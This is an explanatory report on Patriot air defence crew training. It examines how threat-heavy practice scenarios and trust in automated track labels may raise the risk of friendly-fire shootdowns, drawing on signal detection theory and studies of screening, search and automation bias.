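The prototype addressed a more basic problem, which was that the Army's existing laser-based Stinger simulators could register a hit only on an aircraft that carried a receiver, and aircraft in exercises rarely did. A general told Surdu and colleagues about a team that had photographic evidence of a successful shot at a low-flying jet. The team got no credit for the hit, and the jet then "bombed" a brigade command post, putting it out of action for two hours. A mistaken shot at a friendly jet without a receiver would also go unregistered, so gunners could learn little about either error from the result of such an exercise.

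### Why scenarios lean towards heavy attack

The certification team trains units for the worst case. If an enemy opens a war with a large missile attack, a newly arrived battery may have no time to improve, so its commanders want to know beforehand that it can cope. The battles that Graves and colleagues watched therefore gave crews practice in high-intensity air defence. Someone writing a 30-minute scenario with this aim will naturally spend most of it on the attack.

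Certification also rewards handling busier battles. In the battalion programme that Hawley and Mares describe, a soldier had to fight a low-intensity air battle within 90 days of arrival. The soldier then joined a crew that had to fight a mid-intensity battle by 180 days and a high-intensity one by 270. A battle with one slow, puzzling track might be harder to judge than a raid by ten missiles, but it would look less intense.

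Heavy attacks are also easier to grade, because an evaluator can check whether a crew engaged each missile in time and in the right order. Doubtful tracks are harder to grade, since the Patriot experts whom Graves and colleagues interviewed rarely agreed on every aspect of how a crew should think through a scenario. A crew that failed certification over a doubtful track could reasonably argue that another evaluator would have passed it. Scenario authors who need a clear pass or fail therefore have a reason to leave such tracks out.

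Many instructors also lack the time and preparation to write anything more subtle, such as a believable sensor error, which takes more knowledge to script than another incoming missile. Patriot batteries have no official trainer position, so someone does the work on top of other duties. Most of the battery trainers Graves and colleagues encountered were senior lieutenants or sergeants, but one was a junior specialist whose commanders had noticed his "knack for teaching". Many received little or no extra training for the role and relied on their own experience, the unit's existing material, and what they could write themselves.

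Secrecy probably makes this harder. DOT&E keeps the details of Patriot's effectiveness shortfalls in classified reports, so a battery trainer may not have access to the best evidence on how the system goes wrong. When Graves and colleagues asked the certification team how to write realistic scenarios without classified information, the team advised them to invent a war, use widely exported Cold War weapons and avoid restrictive rules of engagement. This was sensible advice for an unclassified product, but restrictive rules are part of what makes real engagements difficult.

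None of these pressures requires anyone to believe that friendly aircraft are unimportant. Each gives a busy author a reason to add another missile.

### The case for threat-heavy practice

There is a serious argument for this emphasis. Graves and colleagues call the loss of a friendly aircrew a terrible tragedy, but they argue that a single missile or bomb carrying a weapon of mass destruction could do far more harm to a concentration of troops or a city. They add that, as of 2017, no crew's decision in recent American combat had let a hostile weapon through. Investigators therefore had cases of friendly fire to study, but none of the potentially worse error.

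Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, a review of research on air defence training for the Army, found the same imbalance. Research on Patriot training over the previous nine years had focused largely on attacks on friendly aircraft. They also warned that peacetime practice often falls short of the demands crews would face in war. If they are right, many crews need more practice against heavy attack, and replacing some of it with quiet friendly traffic could make them worse at a task they already find hard.

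The 2003 war offers some support for training that concentrates on ballistic missiles. In the opening phase, all of Patriot's engagements except the two friendly-fire shootdowns were successful ones against ballistic missiles, so crews and equipment performed well at that task. There were too few engagements to draw firm conclusions, and much of the success was due to the equipment. Still, any change to the training should aim to keep that result while reducing friendly fire.

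Hawley and Mares, among the strongest critics of Patriot training, wanted new crews to start with clear threats and master ordinary battles first, with "no tricks and few ambiguities". They complained that training tended to stop there. Experts told them that the certification a crew needed for real missions amounted to a "learners permit", and an Army inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns had criticised the reliance on rote drills.

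The danger of missing a missile is a better argument for shooting quickly than for the scenario mix. Cobb and colleagues describe the two possible errors as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and mistaking a hostile weapon for a friendly one. Ambiguous tracks can lead to either error. A crew that gets better at telling friendly tracks from hostile ones will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft and let fewer missiles through, so practice with ambiguous tracks also helps protect the people the battery defends.

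The case for shooting quickly depends on how common real missiles are among the tracks that look like them. Suppose a doubtful track is either a missile that would kill 100 people if it got through or a friendly jet with a crew of two, and that a shot always destroys its target. If the chance of a missile is 5 percent, holding fire leads to an expected five deaths and shooting to about two, so the crew should shoot. If the chance is one in a thousand, holding fire leads to an expected 0.1 deaths and shooting still leads to about two, so the crew should hold fire. A crew that has practised mainly on heavy attacks may assume it is in the first situation when it is in the second.

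## How the mix of tracks changes the decision to call one hostile

Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate how many friendly aircraft a crew will call hostile if it expects a heavy attack but faces fewer hostile aircraft. The theory grew out of radar research, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Suppose a crew could combine everything it knows about a track, such as its speed, height, route and IFF reply, into a single score for how hostile the track looks. Most hostile tracks would score higher than most friendly ones, but a friendly jet in a steep dive with a broken transponder might score higher than a slow cruise missile. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap, and no rule can sort every track correctly.

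Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A crew with a d' of 0 cannot tell friendly tracks from hostile ones, while a crew with a d' of 4 will seldom confuse them. More time, a better radar or a better understanding of the cues can raise d'.

The decision criterion is the score above which the crew calls a track hostile. A miss is a hostile track that scores below the criterion, and a false alarm is a friendly track that scores above it. Lowering the criterion reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A crew has to improve its sensitivity to reduce both errors at once.

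Researchers can work out both quantities from a person's answers. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, and c is the criterion measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. A crew that calls 90 percent of hostile tracks and 20 percent of friendly tracks hostile has z values of 1.28 and −0.84. Its d' is 2.12 and its c is −0.22, where the minus sign means the crew leans towards calling tracks hostile. Another crew with the same d' could shoot at far fewer friendly aircraft because it demands more evidence.

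The best place for the criterion depends on how common each kind of track is and how bad each error would be. If correct decisions cost nothing, a crew minimises its expected losses by calling a track hostile whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a hostile track than from a friendly one by at least this ratio:

(share of friendly tracks / share of hostile tracks) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

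If there are nine friendly tracks for every hostile one, and the two kinds of error are equally serious, a track should be called hostile only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a hostile track as from a friendly one. The criterion then belongs at d'/2 + ln(ratio)/d' from the peak of the friendly curve, where ln is the natural logarithm and the ratio is nine in this case.

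### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are for a hypothetical crew with a d' of 2 that has adjusted its criterion perfectly to the mix of tracks and the costs in the first two columns.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Friendly tracks called hostile | Hostile tracks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Equal | 54% | 2% |
| 5% | Equal | 0.7% | 68% |
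| 5% | 20 times | 16% | 15% |
| 33% | 20 times | 56% | 2% |

A crew adapted to practice in which 90 percent of tracks are hostile needs very little evidence to call a track hostile, because its required ratio is only one ninth. It calls about 54 percent of friendly tracks hostile, but only one practice track in ten is friendly, so it makes about seven mistakes in 100 practice tracks. If it keeps the same criterion when only 5 percent of tracks are hostile, it will call about 510 of the 950 friendly tracks in every 1,000 hostile.

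A crew that is adapted to the mix with fewer hostile tracks, and treats both kinds of error as equally bad, has a required ratio of 19. It calls fewer than 1 percent of friendly tracks hostile, but it misses about 68 percent of real threats. This is the lowest total error rate possible at a d' of 2, but no commander defending a city would want a crew that misses so many threats.

This result comes from treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio for the same mix of tracks falls to 0.95, and the crew misidentifies about 16 percent of friendly tracks and 15 percent of hostile ones.

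Practising against too many threats can be better than knowing the true mix of tracks but ignoring how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, although it is much worse than getting both right. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 20, the crew from threat-heavy practice loses about 530 over 1,000 tracks in the quieter sky. The crew that knows the mix but ignores the difference between the two errors loses about 690, and a crew that takes account of both loses about 310.

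### How practice can confuse base rates with costs

The base rates and the relative harm of the two errors are separate fractions in the formula, but only their product sets the crew's criterion. In a sky with 5 percent hostile tracks, a crew that considered a miss 171 times as bad as a false alarm would use the same criterion as the crew fitted to 90 percent hostile practice. The two crews would fire at the same tracks, so an instructor watching them could not tell which crew expected mostly hostile tracks and which considered a miss far worse than a false alarm.

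A crew that has learned when to fire but not why does not know what to adjust when conditions change. If intelligence officers learn that the enemy has no aircraft left, hostile aircraft become less likely, but missing one would do as much harm as before. If a battery moves from an empty supply depot to a city, missing a hostile aircraft would do more harm, even if the traffic stays the same.

Practice can also make a crew count the same danger twice. Commanders may fill scenarios with missiles because letting one through would be terrible. If they also stress this to the crew, the crew may weigh that harm again, on top of a base rate already inflated because of it. The last row of the table shows the result when a third of practice tracks are hostile, as in the compressed battle in the previous section. A crew that expects this mix and counts a miss as 20 times worse than a false alarm calls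 56 percent of friendly tracks hostile. That is about the same share as for a crew that expects 90 percent of tracks to be hostile and treats both errors as equally bad. Scenario authors may have good reasons to show rare events more often than they occur, but the crew needs to know that they have done so.

The mix has the greatest effect on the tracks that are hardest to judge, because the formula divides the adjustment by d'. If d' falls from 2 to 1, the crew adapted to practice with 90 percent hostile tracks calls 96 percent of friendly tracks hostile. If d' rises to 4, it calls only 7 percent hostile. A crew with these mistaken expectations could therefore identify ordinary airliners correctly for years and go wrong only when it met an ambiguous track.

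### Experiments with rare and common targets

People move their criteria in the direction the theory predicts. Much of the evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which participants look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. The prevalence of a target is the proportion of images that contain it.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues began much of this work. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent in a simulated baggage search, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of ways to reduce such misses. Training with many threats is closer to the opposite case, where targets are common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, reproduces the summary of an experiment in which 98 percent of bags contained a target. Participants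 became more willing to report a target and raised more false alarms. They did not give these frequent "target" answers any faster, so haste does not explain the errors.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the most complete review of rare targets, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, between 1 and 30 percent, with one near 50 percent. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Larger differences in prevalence went with larger shifts, and professional screeners and radiologists did not clearly differ from novices.

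The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also identified roughly 140 eligible comparisons but could obtain usable data for fewer than half. The direction of the effect is still about as well established as any finding in this field. There is much less evidence on very common targets, although that evidence matters more for threat-heavy practice.

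People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target they rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If crews learn in the same way, scenarios with many friendly aircraft may do little to help them recognise one rare kind of friendly track.

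### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and his colleagues also tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also led to more false alarms. The researchers inserted short bursts, in which targets were common and participants learned at once whether each answer was right, between long stretches with rare targets and no feedback.

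According to Caruso and colleagues, people kept the lower criterion after the burst, when they went back to searching for rare targets. Wolfe and his colleagues obtained this result with ordinary participants and later with newly trained airport screeners. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, found similar persistence when people judged images of skin lesions, a task closer to identifying a track already on the screen.

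A burst of this kind is a remedy at an airport, but it resembles the normal cycle of an air defence battery, in which crews go through certification battles with feedback and then a quiet deployment with very little feedback. If bursts affect crews as they affect screeners, certification will leave a crew more ready to call tracks hostile just as hostile tracks become rare.

The effect may be weaker in crews. The experiments measured persistence from one block of images to the next, while a deployment lasts months. An after-action review is also more like feedback at the end of a block than feedback after every image. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image enlarged the shift in criterion, but they found no reliable effect from end-of-block feedback, for which they had only six estimates, all from one publication.

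Without feedback, weeks of friendly traffic may not correct a crew's expectations. In some classification experiments, people who weren't told whether their answers were right began to apply a category more broadly when they saw fewer examples of it. A crew that no longer saw real threats might similarly start to treat slightly odd friendly tracks as threats. But the skin-lesion study found only a weak effect, and experiments with road hazards and blood cells found no reliable one.

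### Artificial threats in airport screening

Airports already alter the mix during real work to make threats less rare. They use threat image projection, software that inserts prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was artificial. Airports also use the method to measure how well each screener finds threats.

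Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these insertions, which 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The software put an artificial item into 2.9 percent of bags. The screeners also faced 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on artificial items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test.

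However, screeners detected 79 percent of the real items in covert tests and a higher proportion of the artificial ones. In earlier research at an international airport, screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. Hit rates on artificial items also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues suggest that screeners may have begun to recognise images they had seen before, an advantage that Patriot crews also have when they rerun a scenario.

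The airport data show that artificial threats can measure a screener's skill, but not that they reduce misses, because every screener worked with them and there was no comparison group. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* had one, and found that inserting extra targets into a breast-screening task improved detection no more than having a second person check the images.

The software at this airport also recorded only whether screeners found the artificial items, not how often they raised false alarms on ordinary bags. A screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect hit rate but stopped the checkpoint from working. Similarly, a crew can pass a simulated battle that contains only missiles by firing at everything. To measure a crew's criterion, a scenario needs enough friendly tracks to give the crew chances to call one hostile by mistake.

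A battery could not copy the airport method directly. A screener who flags an artificial gun looks at the bag again, but a crew that fired at an artificial track during real operations would launch a live missile into airspace that friendly aircraft might be using.

### Whether a warning or a penalty can correct the criterion

A simpler precaution would be to warn a crew that its deployment will involve far fewer threats than its practice did. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, tested such a warning on 48 students. The students played firefighters in smoke-filled virtual buildings, where they had to remove explosive cylinders and then rescue a trapped person. Each building contained 25 cylinders, and the explosive ones differed from the harmless ones only in width.

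Half the students trained in buildings with about two explosive cylinders and half in buildings with about six. Before the test, the researchers truthfully told each student whether to expect far fewer explosives, many more or a similar number. Among those tested with about two explosives, the students who had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two, even though they had just been told that explosives would be much rarer. An alarm, the threat of an explosion and slower movement made students feel more pressure but did not change this pattern.

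The experiment had only 12 students in each group, and the test consisted of six short trials without feedback. Removing a harmless cylinder wasted little more than time, so caution was a sensible strategy. The students who had trained with two explosives and then faced six did no worse than those who had trained with six. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that one accurate sentence may not undo recent experience of frequent threats. People can adjust with more exposure. Tai and colleagues cite an experiment in which searchers did so after about ten targets, but a deployed crew might not see that many hostile tracks in a tour.

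Instructors could instead leave the mix alone and stress how serious it is to shoot down a friendly aircraft. In theory this works equally well, since tripling the penalty for a false alarm changes the required ratio as much as tripling the odds that a track is friendly. In practice, people respond to consequences and odds differently. For *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) recruited 319 people online to judge which of two squares contained more dots. In some trials, the researchers told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one.

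For a given sensitivity, the best criterion is the same whether the stated odds or the rewards are unequal. The median shift towards it was 70 to 79 percent of the way when the odds were unequal, but only 28 to 41 percent when the rewards were. Similarly, in Locke and Robinson's reanalysis of an older experiment with musical tones, healthy participants moved about a third of the way to the best criterion when one answer earned four times as much as the other. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence influenced people more than reward did when the two conflicted.

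The results give little support to the idea that lectures on friendly fire can cancel the effect of a threat-heavy mix in training. However, points in a computer task are a poor substitute for the lives of an aircrew, and soldiers may weigh real consequences more heavily.

### Shoot or don't shoot

Experiments with simulated guns test a decision closer to firing a weapon. *Friendly fire and the proportion of friends to foes* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which seven university students cleared the floor of a building in a small-arms simulation, while research assistants played friends and foes in varying proportions. *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with seven participants and three proportions of foes, probably the same one. It also reports a second experiment, in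 which 13 people completed one version with many foes and another with few. Participants were more likely to shoot a friend when foes were common.

Wilson and his co-authors suspected that the participants had trouble stopping a habitual response. They based their design on a laboratory task in which people press a button for almost every signal but must not press it for a rare one. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) gave 30 people versions of this task in which 50, 65, 80 or 95 percent of signals required a press. People responded faster as that proportion rose, which left them less time to notice an exception.

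Trained soldiers make these errors too. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers did a simulated shooting task in which they were supposed to shoot most of the targets. They fired at about 40 percent of the targets they should not have shot, whether or not they had done a tiring mental task beforehand.

Researchers disagree about whether people make errors in these tasks because they stop paying attention and do not register what they are looking at, or because they register it but have set too lenient a criterion for responding. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, tested the inattention account by showing each signal only briefly and then covering it with a pattern, so that a distracted person could not catch up. They concluded that inattention was an unlikely explanation.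 If they are right, changing the mix of targets in training should help, because the mix makes the criterion lenient.

The friend-and-foe experiments had very small samples, and their error rates should not be applied to missile crews. A person with a gun can fire on impulse, whereas a Patriot engagement in semi-automatic mode takes several deliberate steps by two people. Even the crew that had about a minute to decide in 2003 had far longer than someone who meets a stranger in a doorway. The experiments are more useful for showing that frequent foes make people quicker to fire than for estimating how many friendly aircraft a crew would shoot down.

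### From single images to a crew with procedures

The participants in these experiments were not identifying radar tracks, and several features of a crew's work could weaken the effect of the mix. Most importantly, a crew can check more than one cue. If the cues are independent and the crew combines them properly, the square of the combined d' equals the sum of their squared d' values, so four cues with a d' of 1 each give a combined d' of 2. In the earlier calculation, a d' of 2 would reduce the share of friendly tracks called hostile after threat-heavy practice from 96 percent to 54 percent. A procedure that makes a crew check speed, height, route and IFF before firing can thus protect friendly aircraft even if the crew's expectations are badly wrong.

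Cues on an air defence display are often not independent. Patriot's software may use a missing IFF reply to classify a track as a missile, so a crew that treats the missing reply and the missile label as separate evidence is partly counting one fact twice. A crew short of time will check fewer cues, and it may accept the label if it has learned through practice to trust the automation.

A second crew member helps less than if the two made independent errors, because in a Patriot station both look at the same tracks and labels and have usually practised on the same scenarios. If each called 54 percent of friendly tracks hostile and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 29 percent of friendly tracks.

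Rules of engagement limit the crew's discretion too. A rule might allow the crew to fire only if a track is outside every friendly corridor, is heading for a defended site and has not answered an IFF query. The crew then has no general criterion for hostility to adjust. But it still has to judge whether a track near the edge of a corridor is inside or outside, and expectations can influence that judgement.

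In the search experiments, people can also miss a target by giving up the search too soon, as a baggage screener might miss a gun. Crews mostly do not have this problem, because a doubtful track is already on the screen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses occur because people get used to pressing the "no target" button. We would learn little about a crew's judgement from these misses, though the shift in criterion that Caruso and colleagues measured is more relevant.

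Watching a radar display is also continuous, while most experiments show one image at a time and require an answer to each. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments without separate trials, in which the frequency of targets did not affect false alarms. The proposed explanation is that people who must answer on every trial can guess from how often earlier trials contained a target, while people who watch and wait are under no pressure to guess. A Patriot crew spends most of a shift watching and waiting. Once the system labels a track as an incoming missile, though, the crew must decide on it within a short time, which is much more like a single trial.

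Finally, crews might keep separate expectations for different kinds of track. They could reasonably expect nearly every apparent ballistic missile to be hostile and nearly every aircraft to be friendly. Son, Park and Hyun, in the *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, tested whether people can hold separate criteria for two tasks. Participants alternated between two searches, one with a target prevalence of 10, 50 or 90 percent and the other always at 50 percent. The prevalence in one search affected answers in the other when the items looked alike, but not when they looked different. On a Patriot scope, missiles and aircraft are both small symbols moving across the screen. Long practice against ballistic missiles could therefore lead a crew to call an aircraft hostile on less evidence, even if its scenarios never include a hostile aircraft.

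## How practice teaches crews to trust the automation

By the time a Patriot crew looks closely at a track, the computer has usually labelled it. The mix of tracks a crew sees in training affects how much evidence it needs before calling a track hostile and how much weight it gives the computer's label. Crews can come to accept labels without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Hawley and colleagues report that when Major General Vane asked for help after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, one of his worries was operators' "absolute trust in automation".

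A crew can come to trust the automation by reasoning sensibly from its own experience. If every track that the system labelled a missile in training was a missile, the crew has no evidence that the label can be wrong.

### How often a missile label is wrong

The real rates are secret, but suppose the software recognises 99 percent of missiles and mislabels 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft as missiles. The table shows what a crew would see on average in three settings.

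| Setting | Missiles | Friendly aircraft | Missiles labelled as missiles | Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles | Missile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Operations | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |
| Quiet operations | 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |

The software is the same in every row, but for the same 10 missiles, the crew sees a hundred times as many false missile labels in operations as in practice, because a hundred times as many friendly aircraft fly past. A crew that fought two such practice battles a week would see about one false missile label a year on average, and would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none in a given year.

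The last row is closer to most deployments, in which missiles are rare. The software still labels 99.9 percent of all tracks correctly, but half of its missile labels are wrong, and the crew needs the figure for missile labels when it decides whether to fire. In a week without missiles, any missile label is wrong, however good the software is.

Adding friendly aircraft to scenarios would help only if the training simulator runs the weapon's classification software. If the scenario's author assigns the labels instead, a crew could watch 100,000 friendly aircraft and see only the classification mistakes that were scripted.

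### What a run of correct labels teaches

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's true reliability changed without warning in most versions of the task, in one case falling from 90 to 30 percent. The students' estimates moved in the right direction, but they lagged behind the true reliability and never fully matched it. The aid's latest answer strongly affected the estimates.

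A simple learning rule describes this kind of behaviour:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how quickly the person learns. The version that fitted the students best overall combined a slow learner with a fast one. People mostly followed the slow estimate but switched to the fast one when the aid surprised them. In the first experiment, α was about 0.03 for the slow learner and 0.35 for the fast one.

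With those values, a single error after a long run of correct labels would cut the fast estimate from nearly 100 percent to 65 percent. Five more correct labels would bring it back to about 96 percent. If crews learn in the same way, one mislabelled track may make them wary for the rest of a battle but have little effect by the following week. But the students differed a good deal, and some hardly changed their estimates. They also learned the right answer after every ship, which a deployed crew seldom does.

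An experiment with radiologists came closer to what happens when a crew trains on correct labels and then meets wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

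Every radiologist saw the correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that opening run from the effect of bad advice in general. Other research suggests that consistency matters. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people accepted more wrong advice from constantly accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied.

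Correct labels may also keep a crew from learning to judge tracks for itself. The psychologist Gary Klein warned that when automation filters information, newcomers never see the raw cues often enough to learn what they mean, and Hawley and colleagues apply his argument to air defence. A crew that can always pass a scenario by accepting the label has little reason to look up a track's speed and height, so it may not know how to interpret them when a label is wrong.

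### Practising with automation that fails

The obvious remedy is to let trainees see the automation fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on 24 engineering students, later excluding one. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could call up the underlying readings to check the diagnosis, and they had spent a four-hour session learning to find faults without the aid.

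The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the others, it failed to detect two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure they noticed.

In the test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 percent also missed that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures. The next time the aid missed a fault, the gap almost disappeared: 22 percent of the first group missed it too, compared with 18 percent of the second. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the second had learned in training. An air defence crew that learns this way may lose a friendly aircraft or a defended site in the process.

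The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but diagnosed it wrongly. About three quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair, and the groups did not differ. Most of them had not looked at all the readings they needed. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong advice had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong, so a crew may check the right data and still accept a wrong label from the automation.

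An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the reverse result. Trainees who saw wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

For a Patriot crew, a missed fault is like a missile that the system fails to label, and a wrong diagnosis is like a friendly aircraft that it labels as a missile. Scenarios with unlabelled missiles might teach a crew to watch the scope more carefully without making it more sceptical of missile labels. They could even make the crew less sceptical, because if the system sometimes misses missiles but is right about every one it reports, the crew will correctly conclude that missile labels in training can be trusted.

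A later experiment gives some support to this. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process, using automation that either worked perfectly, missed some faults or misdiagnosed some. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test.

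These were small experiments with novices, and the percentages in the spacecraft study come from groups of about ten. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The spacecraft results fit a weaker version of that conclusion, since practice with failures greatly reduced one type of error but did not eliminate it. They give much less reason to expect that a few scripted faults will make a crew careful in general.

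### Whether a warning is enough

Warnings are cheaper than new scenarios and sometimes work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study, reports three experiments in which people classified items with advice from an AI model that made systematic errors. The researchers told some participants how often the model was wrong in the first experiment, and gave only a general warning in the second. In both, warned participants made fewer errors and followed fewer of the model's biased recommendations.

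The third experiment was less encouraging. A general warning made people less likely to repeat the model's mistakes later, when they worked alone, but it did not stop them from following wrong advice while using the model. The second result matters more here because a Patriot crew always has the system's label in front of it.

How specific a warning is probably matters too. Hawley and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder that people can manage imperfect automation if they know beforehand what kinds of error it makes and why. Warning a crew that the system may mistake a fast, descending jet with a dead transponder for an anti-radiation missile tells them what to look for among 50 tracks, whereas a general warning that "the system can be wrong" does not.

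Wickens and his co-authors also cautioned that an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable can be worse than no aid. They compared it to a life preserver made of concrete, since people hold on to it while it drags them down. The figure is a rule of thumb, and the real threshold must depend on how well people do without the aid. It is unclear whether the figure applies to each label separately. If it does, the missile label in the quiet-sky example above is well below the threshold, even though the software as a whole is 99.9 percent accurate. People often stop using a system they distrust, but Patriot crews have to use the one they are given.

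### Knowing which labels to doubt

Making a crew more suspicious of every label would be a poor solution. If the crew in the second row of the table rejected a fifth of all missile labels at random, it would on average spare 0.2 friendly aircraft and ignore two real missiles, or about ten missiles ignored for each aircraft spared.

The crew would do much better if it knew where the errors occur. Suppose that friendly aircraft return to base along one corridor, that all the false missile labels occur there, and that one missile in ten also comes that way. Every missile label outside the corridor is then right. Inside it, the software correctly labels 0.99 missiles for every friendly aircraft it mislabels, so a missile label there is right about half the time. Overall, 91 percent of missile labels are still right, but no single track has a 91 percent chance of being a missile. The crew could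 then accept missile labels outside the corridor and use its limited time to check tracks inside it.

Hawley and colleagues took the idea of situation-specific trust from work in the 1990s by Raja Parasuraman and others, who argued that operators should learn to recognise when an automated recommendation is suspect. To teach this, instructors would have to explain how reliable the system is, what causes its errors and which conditions make them more likely. But Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared operators could always apply this knowledge, and called for more research.

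An aid's average reliability can differ greatly from its reliability in particular conditions. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students used a simulated submarine periscope to identify ships, with an aid that was right half the time overall but always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. A student who trusted it equally in all weathers would have misjudged it in two of the three. As the title indicates, useful communication from the aid helped people match their trust to its reliability, while superficially human features did not.

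Experiments on target-recognition aids for soldiers suggest that people rely on such an aid more when a target is far away and hard to see. Patriot crews nearly always work under those conditions, because they can almost never see the aircraft.

The newest work on AI assistance suggests that people who see a machine's answers often fail to correct its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that researchers passed to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76. When people saw the model's two best answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but barely improved on those it had got wrong, where they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This pattern did not appear when they instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. A crew might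 likewise judge a doubtful track better if one member read out its speed, height and route before looking at the label.

People may not notice that bad advice has misled them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5 percent of the time when an AI aid was correct and 40 percent of the time when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the aid than without it, but their confidence did not track whether the aid was correct. An officer's confidence in a missile label may therefore reflect little more than the label's presence.

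Future army officers did rather better in an experiment by Kahn and colleagues. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

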